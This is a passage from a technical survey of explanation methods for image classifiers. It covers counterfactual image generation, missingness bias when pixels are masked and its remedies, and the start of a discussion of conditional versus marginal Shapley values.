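Ademi and colleagues set three requirements for the samples. Distribution alignment means variations of an in-distribution image are also in distribution. Diversity means the samples spread in many directions and cross into different classes, because an explanation based on one kind of change would miss the others. Locality means the samples stay close to the original image, since the explanation is about that image.

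These requirements conflict. A sampler that always returned the original photograph would have perfect alignment and locality but no diversity. Reaching other classes usually requires larger changes, which reduce locality. If realistic images near the original vary in only one or two ways, a sampler can become more diverse only by leaving the distribution. Ademi and colleagues had no formula for the best compromise, so they chose their settings by hand, partly by looking at the samples.

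### Scores and running times on portraits

They tested the samplers on 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The classifier sorted the portraits by hair into blond, black, gray, brown and bald, and was right on 91 percent of the validation images.

To measure distribution alignment, they ran each altered image through a network trained on CelebA and took its features h from just before the final layer. The Mahalanobis score is based on

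(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the mean of these features for a class of training images and Σ is their covariance. The score is high when an image differs from the training images in ways that they rarely differ from each other. For comparison, Ademi and colleagues also scored pure noise and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Images | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|
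| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Real portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainted superpixels | 418 |
| Superpixels filled with their mean color | 423 |
| Blurred superpixels | 496 |
| Gray superpixels | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 640 |
| Black superpixels | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

Portraits with black patches scored as further from ordinary portraits than pictures of frogs and trucks did. Black patches also shifted the labels toward "black hair", a clear case of missingness bias. The flow's images probably scored 398 because they are closer to the average face. The score does not mean they are more realistic than real images.

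Mean color, LIME's current default, did much better, scoring only 10 points above real portraits. Lindl and colleagues had found a wider gap between mean color and good inpainting on larger photographs. With about 65 superpixels in such a small image, each covers roughly 8 by 8 pixels, and averaging over so small an area leaves the face recognizable. Mean color did very well on either diversity or locality and failed on the other, presumably because its copies stay so close to the original that their labels rarely change. The diffusion model had the highest diversity.

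Generating 1,000 samples took about 2 seconds with simple fills, 5 seconds with the flow model and 35 seconds with the diffusion model. The time for the generative samplers does not depend on the number of superpixels, and an investigator can reuse the samples with a different division of the image. Unlike LIME, however, the generative samplers need training images similar to the classifier's. The portraits are also an easy case for a generator because they are small and all show one kind of object.

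Ademi and colleagues give an example with perfectly correlated features. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the map would highlight both. They consider this useful for finding unwanted correlations in the data. But the map would highlight the eyes even if the classifier used only the hair. They report that POMELO's maps overlap more closely with hand-drawn outlines of the hair, but that result, which a later section examines, cannot rule this out.

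### What makes a counterfactual image more than an adversarial example

A counterfactual image answers a more specific question than a random variation does, namely what would have to change for the classifier to choose a particular other class. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, state the goal as a search for the image x' that minimizes

d(x', x), subject to f(x') = target class and q(x') ≥ ε

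Here d is the distance from the original image x, f(x') is the class that the classifier assigns to x', and q(x') is how likely x' is among real images of the target class. The last condition requires this likelihood to be at least ε.

Without that condition, the formula describes an adversarial example, an image altered slightly, and usually invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell point out that a counterfactual explanation is usually defined as the smallest change that would have produced a different outcome, and that this definition fits adversarial examples exactly. They discuss two reasons why the smallest change to a photograph tends to be meaningless.

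A small change to an image can change a classifier's output for two reasons. The first is that an image has many pixels, so tiny changes to each can add up. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, moving every value by 0.01 in the right direction changes the total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, although nobody could see the difference. The second reason is that a deep network can amplify a small change at each layer, so even altering a single pixel sometimes changes the class.

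Elliott and colleagues' own remedy needs no generator. It penalizes changes to the responses of the classifier's intermediate layers, which blocks edits that work by amplification. The resulting changes are still invisible, but they are concentrated on the object instead of scattered across the image, so a map of their size can serve as an explanation. The map shows where the classifier is sensitive, but not what the object would have to look like to be classified differently.

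Most other methods enforce the likelihood condition with a generative model, for example by searching a flow's latent codes instead of pixels. According to *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), this keeps each step close to the directions in which real images vary. However, using a generative model does not by itself distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) compares a method for producing each, both of which search with a generative model, and derives an upper bound on the distance between their results. In practice, a counterfactual differs from an adversarial example in that the edit visibly adds features of the target class to the image.

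### Steering a diffusion model toward another class

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier to influence each step in which a diffusion model removes noise.

1. Add noise to the original photograph, stopping halfway to pure noise so that its overall layout survives.
2. Let the diffusion model predict a slightly less noisy image, and also estimate what the finished image would look like.
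3. Run the classifier on that estimate, because an ordinary classifier never saw noisy images in training. Calculate which small change would raise the probability of the target class and which would bring the image closer to the original.
4. Shift the prediction in a combination of these two directions, and repeat until no noise is left.

Each part of the procedure helps meet one condition in the formula. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic, the classifier moves it to the target class, and the distance term keeps it close to the original.

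Even so, the procedure can end in something close to an adversarial example. When Augustin and colleagues steered with an ordinary classifier, the photographs hardly changed, although the classifier assigned them the new label. They therefore added a second, robust classifier, trained to withstand adversarial examples, whose gradients correspond to visible features. The method steers with the robust classifier's gradient, but if that gradient is more than 30 degrees from the gradient of the classifier being explained, the method first rotates it until the angle is 30 degrees. Because the angle stays below 90 degrees, a small enough step still raises the target score of the classifier being explained.

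*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested the procedure without this correction and concluded that the correction prevents adversarial examples. But if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, the corrected step has a component of 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 along the robust one's. The explained classifier's gradient produced almost no visible change on its own, so much of what a viewer sees probably comes from the robust classifier and may not show the explained classifier's reasoning.

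Running time is another difficulty. DiME, an early method from *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), removes all the remaining noise at every step to give the classifier a clean image. Its successor, FastDiME, estimates the clean image instead, which makes it about 20 times faster.

### Moving an image directly between classes

Sevellec and colleagues avoid most of these steps with flow matching, which trains a network to move images smoothly from one set to another. During training, they pair each image with a similar one from the target class. The network learns the direction to move at every point between the two, with an extra penalty when the classifier doesn't assign the result to the target class. To explain a new prediction, they start from the photograph and follow the learned directions.

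The classifier assigned 99.6 percent of their altered handwritten digits and all of their altered CIFAR-10 photographs to the intended class. FastDiME reached only 16 percent on CIFAR-10. This result is weak evidence about diffusion in general, since FastDiME changed the class in 95 percent of cases in a test on skin photographs described below.

Sevellec and colleagues also recorded the classifier's prediction along the path. In most examples, it switched to the target class early, and the rest of the path made the image look more convincingly like that class. The finished image therefore contains many changes that weren't needed to switch the prediction, and a viewer can't tell them from the few that were.

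*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching to separate what makes an image belong to its class from everything else about it. The method first compresses the image into a latent code. It then runs a flow backward, conditioned on the current class, to remove information about that class ("lifting"), and runs the same flow forward, conditioned on the target class, to add the new information ("landing"). For a handwritten 8, lifting should remove what makes it an 8 and keep the slant and thickness of the stroke. The method blends the two classes gradually in small steps and repeats the procedure until the classifier's prediction changes.

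On a version of the handwritten digits with measured stroke properties, the classifier accepted 98.7 percent of the new method's images as the target digit, compared with 94.2 percent from a generator trained on the classifier's outputs and 82.8 percent from a search through latent codes. The new method also preserved slant, thickness and size better than either. It does not need the classifier's gradients, so a person could do the classifying. Cao and colleagues simulated this by using CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to judge whether a face was smiling. After 5 rounds of lifting and landing, 71 percent of 1,024 faces had switched category. After 20 rounds, 99 percent had, but the changes were slightly larger.

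An image altered only until the classifier's answer changes may not be a good example of the new class, because the classifier's boundary between the two classes may be in the wrong place. Cao and colleagues' second version, which they call "reliable", continues past the boundary by adding more information about the target class than it removes. To compare the two versions, they altered photographs of galaxies and used the results as extra training data for a weak classifier that had been trained on a fifth of the dataset.

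| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the photographs | 81.1% |
| The same, plus counterfactuals that stop at the boundary | 79.7% |
| The same, plus reliable counterfactuals | 82.4% |
| All the photographs | 85.3% |

The reliable images helped a little, and the others did harm. Cao and colleagues explain that the images near the weak classifier's boundary carry labels that only the weak classifier would give them. Such labels are a defect in training data, but they may be useful for explanation. If the classifier calls an image a cigar-shaped galaxy and an astronomer disagrees, the image reveals a mistake in what the classifier has learned. The reliable version moves toward images that people and the classifier agree about, so it is more likely to hide such mistakes.

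### Confining the edit to one region

Changing the whole image together avoids scattered evidence but makes it hard to tell which change mattered. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another songbird. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes might have caused the new label, and people are likely to credit whichever one they expected.

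Sobieski and colleagues therefore choose a region in advance and keep every pixel outside it fixed. The generator then inpaints the region with realistic content that changes the classifier's prediction to the target class. Editing only the jay's head and then only its body gives two separate explanations, each with far fewer possible causes for the changed prediction.

Their generator starts from the photograph with noise only in the chosen region and was trained to turn such images directly into complete ones. The classifier therefore receives the intact surroundings at every step, which makes its gradients more useful. A user can draw the region, or software can outline an object from a text prompt. The method can also derive the region from an attribution map by dividing the image into small square cells, adding up the attributions in each, and selecting the highest-scoring cells until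 they cover a set share of the image.

They tested this last option on ImageNet by turning zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and vice versa. With edits confined to 10 percent of the image, the classifier switched to the target class in 94.7 percent of cases, and the FID, a measure of realism where lower is better, was 8.0. For Augustin and colleagues' unrestricted method, the figures were 57.8 percent and 33.1.

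The FID comparison makes the restricted method look better than it is, because an edit that leaves 90 percent of a real photograph untouched will look realistic almost automatically. When Sobieski and colleagues let the region cover the whole animal, the FID for the same task rose to 32.8, almost the same as for the unrestricted method. On a similar task with two breeds of cat, it rose to 52.0, worse than the unrestricted method's 46.6. They attribute part of the increase to having fewer images in this test. The classifier's answer still changed in about 99 percent of cases on both tasks, and how reliably confined edits change that answer is better evidence for the method than FID.

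In one example, the classifier labeled a picture of a cat "tiger" when the method gave tiger coloring to the paws alone or to the snout alone. Editing both at once would not have shown that either change was enough. In another, the method turned one of two cucumbers into a zucchini, and the classifier's answer changed to "zucchini" even though the other cucumber remained.

Sobieski and colleagues describe such results as causal, which is fair for the region as a whole because nothing else changed. Inside the region, though, several features may have changed at once, such as color and texture. The tiger paws also show what would make the classifier predict "tiger", but they don't show that it had used the paws to recognize the cat. And if a classifier relies on both an animal and its background, a successful edit to the animal doesn't show the background's role.

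Confining edits to one region can also rule out the right counterfactual. Sevellec and colleagues excluded from their comparison a method that confines its edits, because turning one class into another, such as a frog into a ship, may require changing the whole image. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* reports a related conflict between scoring counterfactuals by how few features they alter and detecting spurious correlations. If a classifier has learned to associate two features, a good counterfactual may need to change both, which the score would penalize.

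### Medical images and the influence of the generator

A method can use the classifier's gradients to choose the region while the image is changing, instead of fixing it in advance. *MaskDiME* (2026) introduced this for diffusion models that work on pixels, and *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to large medical images. *MedDiME* compresses each image of 512 by 512 pixels into a code of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, and runs the diffusion model on the code. At every step, it selects the positions where a small change would affect the classifier most, taking the top 20 percent for skin photographs or 30 percent for chest X-rays. Only these positions and their immediate surroundings may change, while the rest follows the original image.

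In one test, Zeng and colleagues changed images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, into images of harmless moles, and vice versa. MedDiME's edits switched the classifier's answer in 96.6 percent of cases, compared with 91.8 percent for DiME, and its FID was 24.3, compared with 62.4. MedDiME was also more than 40 times faster. In a second test, the edits added or removed the rulers that appear in some skin photographs. Without the mask, changes spread into areas unrelated to the ruler, and every quality measure worsened. On the X-rays, they removed pacemakers but did not add them, because current diffusion models are not good at drawing them realistically.

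The method is fast, but it explains only the classifier that Zeng and colleagues train on the compressed codes. A hospital that already uses a classifier for ordinary images would first need a way to connect it to the codes.

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using a generator at all. They argue that generators are themselves black boxes, so a viewer cannot tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier or the generator. They found that counterfactuals from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator, resembled each other much more than the original scans did. This suggests that the GAN had learned one way of making any scan look diseased.

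Their alternative begins with a scan classified as healthy and finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. A tool called ReX has already identified the pixels responsible for the diseased classification. The method then places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and moves the pixel values inside it, step by step, toward the values of those responsible pixels. If the scan becomes too different from the original before its classification changes, the method tries a larger rectangle. A clinician can decide where the rectangle goes.

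Kelly and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the answer changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. The method succeeded on 85 percent of 560 brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67 percent of 277 skin photographs within 0.48. At these distances, it did better than the GAN and a diffusion model. When larger changes to the skin photographs were allowed, both of those models did better, sometimes by producing what looked like a different patient's skin.

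The method drops the requirement that the image be likely under the data, so it risks producing adversarial examples. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not to simulate a disease. If a small, medically meaningless patch makes a classifier report a tumor, the classifier's users should know. The method does not fully avoid the problem of replacement pixels, because ReX finds the responsible pixels by covering parts of the diseased scans with a constant value, typically zero. Missingness bias can therefore affect which pixel values the method has to work with.

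## Making the classifier ignore missing pixels

Removed pixels have to be filled in only because the classifier needs a complete image as input. If it could make its prediction from the remaining pixels alone, there would be no need for an inpainting model, which can restore the object that was removed. Jain and colleagues take this view and attribute the problem to how the classifier processes missing regions.

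Several groups have tried to make classifiers ignore missing pixels. Some train the network on images with holes, others switch off the parts that process the missing pixels, and one corrects the output scores without changing the network.

### How large is the bias?

Missingness bias shows up as a change in how often a classifier predicts each class. Let p be the share of ordinary images that it assigns to a class, and q the share after random masking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

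bias = sum over all classes of q·ln(q/p)

The result is zero if masking leaves every share unchanged, and it grows as the shares move apart. Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of brain scans "tumor" and half "healthy", but after masking it labels 20 percent "tumor" and 80 percent "healthy". Then

bias = 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193

If masking had moved the shares only to 40 and 60 percent, a shift one third as large, the bias would have been 0.020, or about a tenth as large.

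The formula compares only totals, so opposite errors cancel. If masking turned every "tumor" into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumor", the shares would stay at one half each and the bias would be zero, although every prediction had changed.

It can also count a reasonable change as bias. If a mask happens to cover a tumor, it removes real evidence, and "healthy" is then a sensible answer. Sridhar and colleagues tested this by leaving the central patches, where tumors are most likely to be, unmasked. The predictions still moved toward "healthy", so the masking itself probably causes at least part of the shift. This problem doesn't arise with ImageNet, which has no class that means "nothing here", and "maze" is clearly a wrong answer for a half-hidden dog.

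### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

Jain and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, divided each into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and blackened more and more of the squares. They ran the results through ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. With half of it black, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They measured this with entropy, which falls as predictions concentrate in fewer classes. Predictions also changed quickly when they blackened the least important squares first, which is hard to explain by the loss of content.

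A vision transformer can leave the squares out.

1. Cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Turn each square into a token, a list of numbers that describes its content and its position.
3. Delete the tokens of the squares to hide.
4. Pass the remaining tokens through the network's attention layers, in which every token draws information from the others. These layers accept any number of tokens, so nothing has to take the place of the deleted ones.

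If a region's outline cuts through a square, the method removes the whole square, so it removes slightly more than the investigator asked for.

The transformer kept most of its predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. For a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. The transformer predicted "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

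Some of the improvement comes from the architecture rather than from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blackened the squares for both models, the transformer was still far less biased than ResNet-50. Dropping the tokens instead brought a further improvement.

They also computed LIME's maps with eight different fill colors and measured how much the top-ranked squares agreed. For ResNet-50, maps made with different colors agreed barely more than random maps would. The transformer's maps were bound to agree perfectly, because removing the tokens leaves no fill color in the calculation, so their agreement doesn't show that they are faithful.

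In a more informative experiment, they removed the squares that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, removing squares in LIME's order changed predictions no faster than removing them at random. For the transformer, its own ranking worked best, followed by the ranking from a second transformer trained with a different random seed. ResNet-50's ranking and the random one had little effect. So the transformer's maps contained information specific to that model, and any such information in ResNet-50's maps was lost in the noise from masking.

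Some errors from masking are less obvious than "maze". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which also relies on dropping tokens, shows masked photographs that transformers still classify correctly but that ResNet-50 assigns to wrong, plausible categories. An investigator who saw only the new label might attribute it to the missing content rather than to the mask.

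### Training on images with holes

Retraining can make convolutional networks, which cannot drop squares, less sensitive to blacked-out ones. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the squares blacked out, leaving the labels and the rest of the training unchanged. Training a network of this size took about 20 hours on four GPUs. The retrained network kept its predictions much longer as squares were removed, and LIME's rankings for it were clearly better than random ones. Retraining the transformer in the same way, with dropped tokens, made almost no difference, so Jain and colleagues consider it unnecessary for transformers.

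*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a more careful reason for training on incomplete inputs. It deals with text, where a special mask symbol serves the same purpose as the gray patch. If a classifier was trained to judge the sentiment of single words, an investigator could explain a prediction by replacing the word with the mask symbol and comparing the scores. Every explanation would then depend on the classifier's response to a symbol that never occurred in training. The random starting weights and the training settings largely determine that response, so the explanation partly reflects the random seed, even though people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

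To fix this, they add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5 to 50 percent of the words visible. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. They claim that the responses to masked text now come mostly from data, though the random seed may still have some influence.

However, keeping the label during retraining can teach the classifier to use the background. If the mask hides the dog in the husky photograph and leaves the snow, the label is still "husky", so the classifier learns to guess the breed from snow. The explanation might then show a reliance on the background that the original classifier didn't have.

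Training on masks also leaves the mask's outline visible. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a gray patch shaped like a pair of sunglasses still shows that there were sunglasses. To measure this, they masked objects along their outlines and recorded the accuracy. They then cut each mask into quarters and moved each one to the opposite corner, which destroyed the shape but kept the area and color the same.

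This comparison used a ResNet-50 trained on images that often contained gray patches. The patches no longer affected its predictions much, but it still seemed to recognize sunglasses and megaliths by the shape of the patch covering them. An explanation based on such masks would underestimate how much the classifier relies on the object and overestimate the importance of whatever was still visible.

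### Carrying the mask through a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi wanted convolutional networks to ignore holes in an image without retraining. Their method, LayerMask, carries the mask from layer to layer. The edge of the hole is difficult because a layer's sliding window covers both visible and hidden cells there. At every layer, LayerMask therefore still has to fill a narrow band inside the hole, just wide enough for the window, with the average of the nearest visible cells. It then runs the layer and discards every result that came only from hidden cells.

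ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70 percent with half of the squares hidden in this way. Averaged over all amounts of random masking, its accuracy was 58 percent with LayerMask, 24 percent with gray squares and 18 percent with black ones. The results with LayerMask also depended less on the shape of the mask than those with either color. However, gray squares worked better than LayerMask on the ResNet-50 trained on images with gray patches, with an accuracy of 72 percent compared with 61 percent.

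*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) switches off the affected parts of the network instead of using the band. Its version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, starts with the image and a mask in which 1 marks a visible pixel and 0 a hidden one (the reverse of the earlier notation).

1. Run a convolutional layer as usual. Its outputs are called activations.
2. Slide a window of the same size over the mask and take the average. This gives, for each activation, the fraction of its inputs that were visible.
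3. Compare this fraction with a threshold τ. If it is above τ, the new mask has a 1 at that position, and otherwise a 0.
4. Multiply the activations by the new mask, which sets the hidden ones to zero. ConvAD does this before the next convolution, and again around any step that changes the size of the grid.
5. Continue with the next layer, using the new mask.

If two cells in a 3 by 3 window are visible, the visible fraction is 2/9, or about 0.22. The activation keeps its value when τ is 0 and becomes zero when τ is 0.3. Chanchal and colleagues set τ to 0 in all their experiments, so only activations with no visible input became zero.

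When the mask hides nothing, ConvAD provably gives the same output as the original network. The average of a window full of ones is 1, which passes the threshold, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. According to Chanchal and colleagues, LayerMask lacks this guarantee, and a network modified with it can give a different output from the original even on a complete image.

ConvAD's main weakness is leakage. Where a window covers both sides of the edge, one activation mixes visible and hidden pixels, and no later step can separate them. A higher threshold removes more of these mixed activations but also loses the visible content in them. Leakage is worst for small, scattered holes. ResNet-50's first layer uses a window of 7 by 7 pixels, so a hole less than seven pixels wide would never fill a whole window, and with τ at 0, ConvAD would switch nothing off.

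Zero may not be neutral inside a network either. Balasubramanian and Feizi tried a version of LayerMask with zeros in place of the averaged band and found strong activations along the edge of the masked region, probably because the jump to zero resembles an edge in the picture. Averaged over several kinds of masking, this version's accuracy was 45 percent, compared with 44 percent for gray patches and 56 percent for the full method.

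### How good are ConvAD's explanations?

Chanchal and colleagues tested three networks (ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2) on 150 images from each of three datasets. In these tests, an explanation is a small set of pixels that is enough by itself for the network to predict the original class. Most of the searches for these sets used ReX, the tool described in the previous section.

Chanchal and colleagues compared ConvAD with four fixed fills on a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat. EfficientNet-V2 classified all five sets of pixels as "ibex", but only ConvAD's set included any part of the animal. This makes ConvAD's explanation the most plausible. It is harder to tell whether it is also the most faithful, because a network might really classify a patch of background as an ibex, and they note that a sufficient set of pixels need not make sense to a person.

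Their main test therefore checks whether an explanation still works when its surroundings change. They pasted each set of pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network still predicted the class. They report that ConvAD's sets did 30 to 40 percent better on average than those from other methods. When the backgrounds were photographs of other objects, which the network could predict instead, only about 20 percent of the pasted sets kept their class at the strictest setting.

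ConvAD's sets were also larger, and a larger piece of an ibex is easier to recognize on any background. The sizes below are for ImageNet photographs, where each set had to keep more than 90 percent of the network's original confidence.

| Network | Size of ConvAD's sets (share of the image) | Size with the four fixed fills |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 11.0% to 21.8% |
| RegNetY-12GF | 15.9% | 6.3% to 10.2% |
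| EfficientNet-V2 | 26.7% | 17.4% to 18.5% |

ConvAD's advantage was clearest for RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, the two networks for which its sets were much larger than those from any fill. One variant of LayerMask produced explanations that transferred well between networks, but Chanchal and colleagues dismiss it because those explanations covered most of the image. The same objection applies to their own result, though less strongly, and comparing sets of equal size would settle it.

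### Correcting the scores after masking

Sridhar and colleagues treat missingness bias as a distortion of the classifier's output that a simple formula can undo. Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies the formula to the logits, the raw class scores that the classifier produces before converting them into probabilities.

1. Run the classifier on ordinary images and note the class it predicts for each.
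2. Mask part of each image, run the classifier again and record the logits z.
3. Replace z by Wz + b, where W is a table of weights that mixes the class scores and b adds a constant to each.
4. Choose W and b to minimize the average of −ln(corrected probability of the class predicted for the unmasked image).

If the classifier predicts "tumor" for the full scan but gives the masked scan a tumor probability of 0.3, the masked scan adds 1.20 to the loss. A correction that raises the probability to 0.7 reduces this to 0.36. The loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and fitting takes a few seconds. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each of several masking rates and using the one whose rate is closest.

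Their brain scans have four classes (three kinds of tumor and "no tumor"), so W and b contain only 20 numbers. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they would contain just over a million, and the correction might fit the examples but fail on new images. For such cases, they suggest a simpler W that rescales each score without mixing them.

They compared MCal with other remedies on a vision transformer, using black patches unless the remedy required something else. The table gives the KL measure of bias (lower is better) for their three sets of medical images.

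| Remedy | Brain MRI | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Replacement with the dataset's mean color | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Making the transformer skip masked patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of 16 on the brain scans, but retraining reduced it to about one eleventh of MCal's level. MCal did best on the other two datasets. The comparison favors MCal somewhat, since it had a separate correction for every masking rate while one retrained network had to handle them all. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal usually does worse than retraining when it uses a single correction. "Replacement" in the table means filling with a flat color, so the results don't show how inpainting would perform.

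The third row shows that leaving patches out made the bias slightly worse on the brain scans. This is surprising, because Jain and colleagues had found that it nearly eliminated the bias on ImageNet. One possible reason is that a transformer shown only a tumor-free part of a scan may reasonably predict the "no tumor" class, which counts as bias under the KL measure.

MCal's low scores are also less impressive than they look. When its loss is at its minimum, the average corrected probability of each class, on the images used for fitting, equals that class's share of the predictions on unmasked images. The KL measure compares almost the same quantities, so a correction could score well by restoring the overall shares while still being wrong about many individual scans. There is some evidence that MCal does more than this, since accuracy on masked images also rose, and the patches that LIME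 and SHAP ranked highest were better able to sustain the prediction by themselves. But no linear correction can recover information the network has lost, so if two different scans produce the same logits after masking, MCal will give them the same prediction.

### Is it still the same classifier?

Inpainting works with any classifier that accepts an image, but most of these remedies have further requirements. Dropping tokens requires a transformer whose code the researcher can change. LayerMask and ConvAD require access to the internals of a convolutional network, and retraining requires training data and computing time. MCal needs only the logits for a set of complete and masked images, but a service that returns only a label does not provide them.

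A more basic objection is that the explanation may describe a different classifier from the one in use. Jain and colleagues raise it against retraining, since anything learned from the retrained network might not hold for the original. Hase and colleagues go further, arguing that even asking how a trained model would have responded to masked inputs if they had been familiar means asking about another model. They avoid the problem by training on masked inputs from the start and deploying that same model. This works for a developer but doesn't help an auditor who has to explain an existing classifier.

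ConvAD and MCal fall in between. ConvAD agrees exactly with the original classifier on every complete image, and MCal, which is fitted to the original's predictions, should agree on nearly all of them. Both differ from the original mainly on masked images, which the deployed classifier never receives. That seems a smaller departure than retraining, but it leaves open what "ignoring" a region should mean for a network never built to do it. Removing tokens, zeroing activations and correcting scores are three different definitions, and the choice matters. Chanchal and colleagues measured the overlap between the pixel sets from different methods, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Sets from different fixed fills scored between 0.56 and 0.78 against each other, but at most 0.47 against ConvAD's.

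Even a perfect way of ignoring pixels shows only what the classifier would predict without information about a region. This helps identify which visible parts are enough for a prediction. A doctor who wants to compare a suspicious spot with healthy tissue still needs to fill the spot with healthy tissue, because that adds evidence against a tumor, while ignoring the spot only removes evidence.

The difference matters most when a classifier uses the absence of something as a clue. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that respond to absent concepts, and includes an experiment on skin photographs in which every harmless mole in the training set appeared with a colorful patch. A classifier trained on such photographs can learn that a patch means "harmless" and that no patch means "malignant". Training it to ignore the patches when they were present helped, but it did best on photographs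 without this bias when it was also trained to ignore their absence. A map made by hiding regions of a photograph without a patch could not reveal the second rule, because there is no patch to hide. An investigator would have to add one and see whether the prediction changed.

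## Correlated features and what an explanation should be true to

Huskies and snow tend to occur together, so the most natural replacement for the snow in a husky photograph is often more snow. People who design explanation methods disagree about whether a replacement should preserve such a correlation or break it.

Researchers have mostly debated this using tabular data, such as loan applications and census records, where they can check small examples by hand. The arguments also apply to images, because anyone who chooses a fill faces the same decision.

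### How Shapley values divide a score

Both sides usually state their case in terms of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of arrival. Let v(S) be the model's output when it knows only the features in a set S. With n features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over every S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S, 3! means 3·2·1, and 0! is 1. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the order is random. With two features, each of the two possible sets has a weight of ½.

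In the invented husky photograph from the first section, the score was 0.90 with the dog and snow visible, 0.70 with the snow grayed out, 0.30 with the dog grayed out and 0.25 with both grayed out. The dog adds 0.45 if it is revealed first (0.70 − 0.25) and 0.60 if it is revealed second (0.90 − 0.30), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.525. The snow adds 0.05 if revealed first and 0.20 if revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.125. The two values sum to 0.65, the full difference between 0.90 and 0.25.

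*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties and only this rule has all four of them. The values add up to the total, features that contribute equally to every set get equal credit, a feature that adds nothing to any set gets none, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate values. These properties concern v but don't determine what it should be. A model needs every input, so someone has to define its output when some inputs are missing.

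### Fur and snow, calculated twice

The two common definitions both hold the known features fixed and average the model's output over possible values of the missing ones.

- Conditional: draw the missing features from p(missing | known), so that they fit the known ones.
- Marginal: draw them from p(missing), their distribution across the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones.

Marginal draws still fit each other because they come from the same record, and lose only their connection to the known features. The names vary, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Conditional values are also called observational, and marginal values interventional. Other papers call conditional values "on-manifold" and marginal values "off-manifold", where the data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.

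Suppose a model has two binary inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if a photograph shows a husky's fur, and the second, x₂, is 1 if it shows snow. Each is present in half of the photographs, and they agree 90 percent of the time, so 45 percent of photographs show both, 45 percent show neither, 5 percent show only fur, and 5 percent show only snow. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For a photograph with both, the averages are as follows.

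| What is known | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Fur and snow | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for snow differs. Nine out of ten snowy photographs show fur, so the conditional method fills in fur nine times out of ten. The marginal method ignores the snow and fills in fur half the time. The conditional Shapley values are

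fur = ½·(1 − 0.50) + ½·(1 − 0.90) = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

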